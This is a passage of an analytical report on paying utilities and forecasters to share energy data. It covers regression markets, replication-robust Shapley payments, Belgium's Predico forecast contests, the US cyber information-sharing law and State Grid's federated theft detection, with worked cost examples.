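
Clinton and colleagues' test could even encourage an honest utility to invent data. If 60% of the others' readings are no larger than $T$ but the mountain utility's honest data predict 30%, its loss is 0.09. It could avoid almost all of this loss by submitting invented readings that resemble the others'. However, ten storm readings among 1,000 could shift the predicted share by at most one percentage point, which would add about 0.0001 to the expected loss. The test would therefore barely penalize a utility for submitting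 ten real storm records, and it wouldn't catch one that invented them.

Small groups make collusion easier. KFCA needs an honest majority, so with five participants at least three utilities must be honest. In Chen and Wang's ring, two colluding neighbors that exaggerate by the same amount pay each other nothing, so each pays only its honest neighbor instead of both neighbors. Dorner and colleagues note that a large enough coalition could shift the average update towards its own updates and so reduce its members' penalties.

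A coordinator could limit these problems by comparing utilities only with others that have similar equipment and weather, but a region may have only one mountain utility. The coordinator could also ask an auditor to confirm a rare event, such as a storm or an attack, from the utility's logs and then waive the payment for that round. The utility would have to let the auditor see some of its most sensitive records.

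## Paid forecasts and legal protection for operators that share data

Most of the payments described so far exist only in simulations. In practice, Belgium's grid operator pays companies for forecasts, the United States shields companies from liability when they report cyberattacks, and State Grid of China has trained a model across its provincial companies. Of these three arrangements, only State Grid's uses federated learning. The table also includes a proposed market for wind-farm data, which researchers have tested on simulated output.

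| Arrangement | What participants share | What they receive | Federated learning? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression market | Wind-farm data, sent to a platform | Money | No | Tested on simulated data |
| Predico, Belgium | Finished forecasts | Money | No | Operating as a pilot |
| US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Information about cyberattacks | Protection from liability | No | In force until December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it |
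| State Grid of China | Encrypted model updates | A shared model | Yes | Tried by five provincial companies |

### Paying for a smaller forecast error

In many electricity markets, wind farms must announce in advance how much power they will deliver, and pay a penalty if they get it wrong. Recent readings from other farms can improve a farm's forecast because the same weather often passes over several farms in turn. *Regression Markets and Application to Energy Forecasting* (Pinson, Han and Kazempour, 2021) describes a market where a farm can pay for such readings.

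1. The buyer posts its forecasting task on a platform and states what it will pay for each unit by which its error falls.
2. Other farms send their data to the platform, which doesn't pass them on to the buyer.
3. The platform fits one model to the buyer's data alone and another to everyone's data.
4. The buyer pays for the difference in error, and the platform divides the money among the sellers by Shapley value.

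The buyer's payment is

$$\phi\, T\,(L_{\text{own}} - L_{\text{all}})$$

where $\phi$ is the price it stated, $T$ is the number of time steps, and $L_{\text{own}}$ and $L_{\text{all}}$ are the average errors of the two models.

In the paper's first example, the buyer pays €0.10 per time step for each unit of reduction in its average squared error, over 10,000 time steps. The error is 1.191 with the buyer's own data and 0.087 with data from two sellers, so the buyer pays 0.10 × 10,000 × 1.104 = €1,104. One seller receives €250.70 for its only data series. The other receives €810.00 for one series and €43.30 for a second. Because the series are unrelated, the payment for each matches the error reduction it would provide on its own.

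The buyer pays once for the better fit to past data and again for the improvement in new forecasts. Sellers can't expect to gain by adding noise to their data, because noise makes the data less useful and lowers the payment.

The buyer has a reason to understate its price. If each unit of error is worth €0.10 to it, the €1,104 it pays equals its entire gain from the data. By stating €0.05, it would pay €552 and keep the other €552. The sellers would still take part because, in the model, they accept any payment.

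Pinson and colleagues tested the market with realistic but simulated output from nine wind farms in South Carolina, all within 150 km of one another. Each farm bought data from the other eight to forecast its own output an hour ahead. In the 10,000 hours after the fitting period, the purchased data reduced the farms' mean squared errors by between 8% and 22%.

One farm paid $10,856 for 20,000 hours of data, including the fitting period. At the paper's example price of $40 per megawatt-hour, that is about 2% of the farm's electricity sales. Two farms in the same county received just over half of the money. A farm can sell the same reading to all eight other farms.

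The researchers set the price buyers paid and set the sellers' asking price to zero. The test therefore shows what the data were worth at those prices, but not whether a wind farm would sell them. Pinson and colleagues acknowledge that real sellers would consider the cost of collecting data, the loss of privacy and the risk of helping competitors in the same electricity market.

### Selling the same data twice

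As under Truth-Shapley, a seller can gain by entering copies of its data under false names. *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018) gives an example with two sellers whose data are identical. They should each receive half of the money, but if one of them enters a single copy, the Shapley value gives it two-thirds. With $K$ copies, its share is

$$\frac{1+K}{2+K}$$

If the buyer pays €900, one copy raises the dishonest seller's income from €450 to €600, and four copies raise it to €750. With four copies, the honest seller's income falls to €150, and the forecast is no better.

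*Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* (Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson, 2023) traces the problem to how the platform values a data series. The platform has to estimate how well the model would perform without the series, and it usually does this by filling the gap with values predicted from the remaining series. A copy then seems valuable because the platform can use it to reconstruct the original.

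Falconer and colleagues instead fill the gap with typical values of the missing series, regardless of the values in the other series. A series then earns money only if the model uses it directly. If a seller disguises a copy by adding random noise, the model gives the copy a weight of zero because the original is more accurate. The copy earns nothing, and the other sellers' payments don't change. The proof relies on that noise, so it doesn't cover exact duplicates, but a platform could easily spot those.

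The new method also pays farms more when the model depends more on their current readings. Falconer and colleagues compare this to paying power plants to be available when the grid needs them, because a forecast may get worse if a farm's data stop arriving.

They tested the method on the same South Carolina farms, with one farm entering four copies of its readings. That farm earned more than any other seller under the usual approach, but under the new method it earned the same as it would have without the copies. The forecasting loss fell by 10.6% on the fitting data and 13.3% on new data, and the copies did not change either figure.

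However, the researchers left out two farms because their readings were too similar to the buyer's. In the earlier study, those two farms had received just over half of the same buyer's money. When data series are very similar, the new method can produce erratic payments until the platform has collected enough data. This could matter in practice because neighboring farms often have similar readings.

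Other methods reduce the payment for similar data, which also penalizes honest farms with similar weather and can leave part of the buyer's money undistributed. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) suggests choosing a contribution score that gives more weight to what a participant adds to medium-sized and large groups, because such scores tend to resist copying better.

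Falconer and colleagues present these markets as a way to motivate federated learning, because buyers receive an improved model rather than the sellers' records. But the platform still collects those records, which is what federated learning is meant to avoid.

### Predico's competition for forecasts

Companies can sell forecasts instead of handing over records. *Prediction Markets with Intermittent Contributions* (Vitali and Pinson, 2025) describes a forecast market that sellers can enter or leave at any time. The design takes their past performance into account.

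Predico, a platform developed by the Portuguese research institute INESC TEC, runs a market of this kind for Elia, Belgium's grid operator. According to INESC TEC's *The platform that seeks to revolutionise the forecasting of energy production*, Predico grew out of a project that used live data from some wind and solar farms to improve forecasts for others. By September 2026, it had been running in operational pilots for more than a year (Andrade, 2026, *Predico*), but INESC TEC still calls it a proof of concept.

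Forecasters predict the output of Belgian offshore wind farms and solar panels and send Predico only their forecasts, keeping their data and models to themselves. According to INESC TEC's *Our forecasting models*, Predico combines these into one forecast, giving more weight to forecasters that did well over the previous five days. This isn't federated learning, because the forecasters don't train a shared model.

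INESC TEC's *Elia Program* lists prizes of €7,000 a month for each resource, such as offshore wind. Elia divides this equally among four contests. The next 24 hours and the next calendar day each have one contest for forecasts of a single value and one for forecasts of a likely range. The table shows how Elia divides each contest's €1,750.

| Prize | Single-value forecasts | Range forecasts |
|---|---|---|
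| 1st place for the month | €280 | €300 |
| 5th place for the month | €90 | €105 |
| 6th to 10th place | €70 each | €70 each |
| 11th place | €25 | €25 |
| Daily prizes for the top five | €500 in total | €500 in total |
| Smallest peak error among the month's top five | €100 | none |

A company that won every possible prize would earn €2,160 a month for one resource, while a company in twelfth place that never finished in a day's top five would earn nothing.

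INESC TEC's *Participation Rulebook*, which the institute describes as legally binding, divides the money differently. Half depends on rank, and half on how much each forecast improves the combined one, measured by Shapley values or a similar score.

Paying forecasters only by their accuracy rank can undervalue those with unusual methods or data. Suppose two forecasts are each 8 megawatts too high and a third is 12 megawatts too low. The third is the least accurate, but including it reduces the error of a simple average from 8 megawatts to 1.3. Payment by rank alone would give the third forecaster the least, even though that forecast improves the average most.

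Predico deals with copying through its entry rules. Each company or person can have only one account and submit only one forecast of each quantity. Applicants must provide at least 30 days of past forecasts, which Elia expects to be at least as accurate as its current forecast.

*Collaborative Forecasting Platform* (Carstens, Andrade and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Elia and INESC TEC, reports that after a year of operation, the combined forecasts of the next day's offshore wind and solar output had 6% to 8% less error than the forecasts Elia was using. They also scored 7% to 14% better on predicted ranges.

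Jungle, a company that supplies forecasts to Predico, gives a similar figure for offshore wind. Gomes writes in *Powering Renewable Intelligence* that the combined forecast was 7% better than the existing benchmark over five months and 4.7% better than the best commercial forecaster on the platform. If both figures use the same measure of error, that forecaster beat the benchmark by only about 2.4%, so most of the improvement came from combining forecasts.

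More than 30 forecasters took part, according to Gomes. Unlike the simulated participants in most incentive studies, they could decide whether the reward was worth the effort. However, many are companies that sell forecasts, and Elia publishes the input data it holds. Their participation is therefore weak evidence of how a utility would respond if it had to share confidential fault records.

The published accuracy figures also don't separate the effect of the prizes from the effect of combining forecasts. Predico accepts forecasts for two to ten days ahead without paying for them, so researchers could compare participation in the paid and unpaid contests. The comparison would be imperfect because longer-range forecasts are harder and unpaid results still help a company build a reputation.

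### Protection from liability

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects businesses from liability when they voluntarily share cyberattack data with federal agencies, according to *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Businesses receive this legal protection instead of money for sharing.

Congress has let the law lapse twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). One lapse came during the 2025 government shutdown. A temporary funding bill then extended the law until December 11, 2026. As of late November, Congress had not agreed on a longer renewal.

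DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries want the legal protection to last through 2035. The proposal has stalled in the Senate because Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

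*Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026) reports that industry groups and federal officials have warned that companies may share less if the protection lapses. It also quotes a policy manager at a security company who considers short renewals counterproductive. These are predictions, and the industry groups want the law renewed. A count of what companies shared before, during and after the two lapses would be better evidence.

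The legal protection reduces the legal risk of taking part but gives a company no extra benefit for sending a more useful report. A company that expects nothing in return for its information still has no financial reason to share it.

It is also unclear how much the law would help a federated project. An update to a model of electricity demand contains no information about cyberattacks. An update to an attack detector might contain some, but it is a list of parameters, so a company's lawyers would have to decide whether the law covers it. Training can last for months, so the protection might lapse after a utility has joined, and the utility would then have to decide whether to continue.

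### State Grid's provincial companies

State Grid has used federated learning to identify customers who steal electricity. Theft is rare, so each provincial company has few examples to learn from. In *Federated Learning in Big Data Application and Sharing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues describe how five of these companies put their billing, voltage and current records into a common format and trained a model together. Each company encrypted its updates, and State Grid's customer service center averaged them without being able to read them.

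| Model | Customer records | Reported accuracy | Share of theft detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company alone, on average | 10,000 | 30.4% | 50% |
| Five companies together | 50,000 | 70.5% | 60% |

The accuracy figures probably measure the share of flagged customers who were stealing, since 30.4% would be implausibly low as the share of all customers the model classified correctly.

On that reading, the shared model would save many inspections. For every 100 cases of theft, a model trained by one company would find 50 and wrongly flag about 114 honest customers. The shared model would find 60 and wrongly flag about 25. Yang and colleagues give no details of the test data, and they report only averages, so it isn't clear whether every province benefited.

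State Grid also gives credits to companies that make a finished model available to other provinces, but Yang and colleagues don't explain what the credits are worth or whether they influenced anyone's decision to take part.

The provincial companies belong to the same group, so State Grid can order them to participate. They also serve different provinces, so they are unlikely to lose customers by helping one another. The results show that pooling can help real power companies, but they don't show what would persuade independent ones to join.

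Encryption would also make it difficult to pay companies according to their contributions. A coordinator that can't read individual updates can't easily test them, and Yang and colleagues assume that participants are honest. That may be reasonable within one group, but a coordinator paying independent utilities would need another way to check their updates.

### Costs that a price per record leaves out

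Many of the models described earlier represent a participant's cost as a fixed amount per data point. That suits the work of cleaning records or the electricity used in training, but legal and security risks often don't grow in proportion to the number of records. A more realistic cost for sharing $q$ records might be

$$C(q) = F + cq + \rho D$$

where $F$ is the cost of legal and security reviews, $c$ is the handling cost per record, $\rho$ is the chance of a legal claim and $D$ is the damage if one succeeds.

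Suppose a review costs a utility €2,000 and handling costs €0.01 per record. The utility also faces a 0.1% chance of losing €1 million, an average loss of €1,000, however many records it shares.

| Records shared | Handling | Review and expected legal loss | Total cost | Cost per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | €50 | €3,000 | €3,050 | €0.61 |
| 10,000 | €100 | €3,000 | €3,100 | €0.31 |
| 20,000 | €200 | €3,000 | €3,200 | €0.16 |

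A coordinator that observed the middle case might conclude that records cost €0.31 each. At that price, a utility with only 5,000 records would lose €1,500 by joining, while one with 20,000 would receive €3,000 more than its costs. The coordinator would do better to pay each utility €3,000 for joining plus slightly more than €0.01 per record, which would recruit both for about €6,250. At €0.31 per record, the larger utility's data alone would cost €6,200.

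Legal protection that removed the risk of a claim would reduce the joining payment by €1,000 without changing the price per record. If the protection lapsed, the coordinator would have to add the €1,000 back, or utilities might leave.

Even this formula treats a small chance of a large loss as equivalent to its average cost. A small utility that couldn't survive a €1 million claim would probably want much more than €1,000 to accept the risk. The formula also leaves out harm to others. If leaked records helped an attacker cause a blackout, customers and neighboring grids would bear much of the damage, so a payment that satisfied the utility could still be too low to justify the public risk. No payment can make a disclosure acceptable where the law forbids it.

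The risk also depends on what a participant shares and with whom. Predico's forecasters never share their records, and State Grid's companies share updates only within their own group. A utility that sent updates to a competitor's coordinator would face higher risks than either, even if it used the same number of records.

None of the arrangements described here pays independently owned utilities to train a model through federated learning. A coordinator could test such payments in the field by offering different amounts to similar utilities, letting them refuse, and recording which ones joined, what they contributed and how much the model improved.
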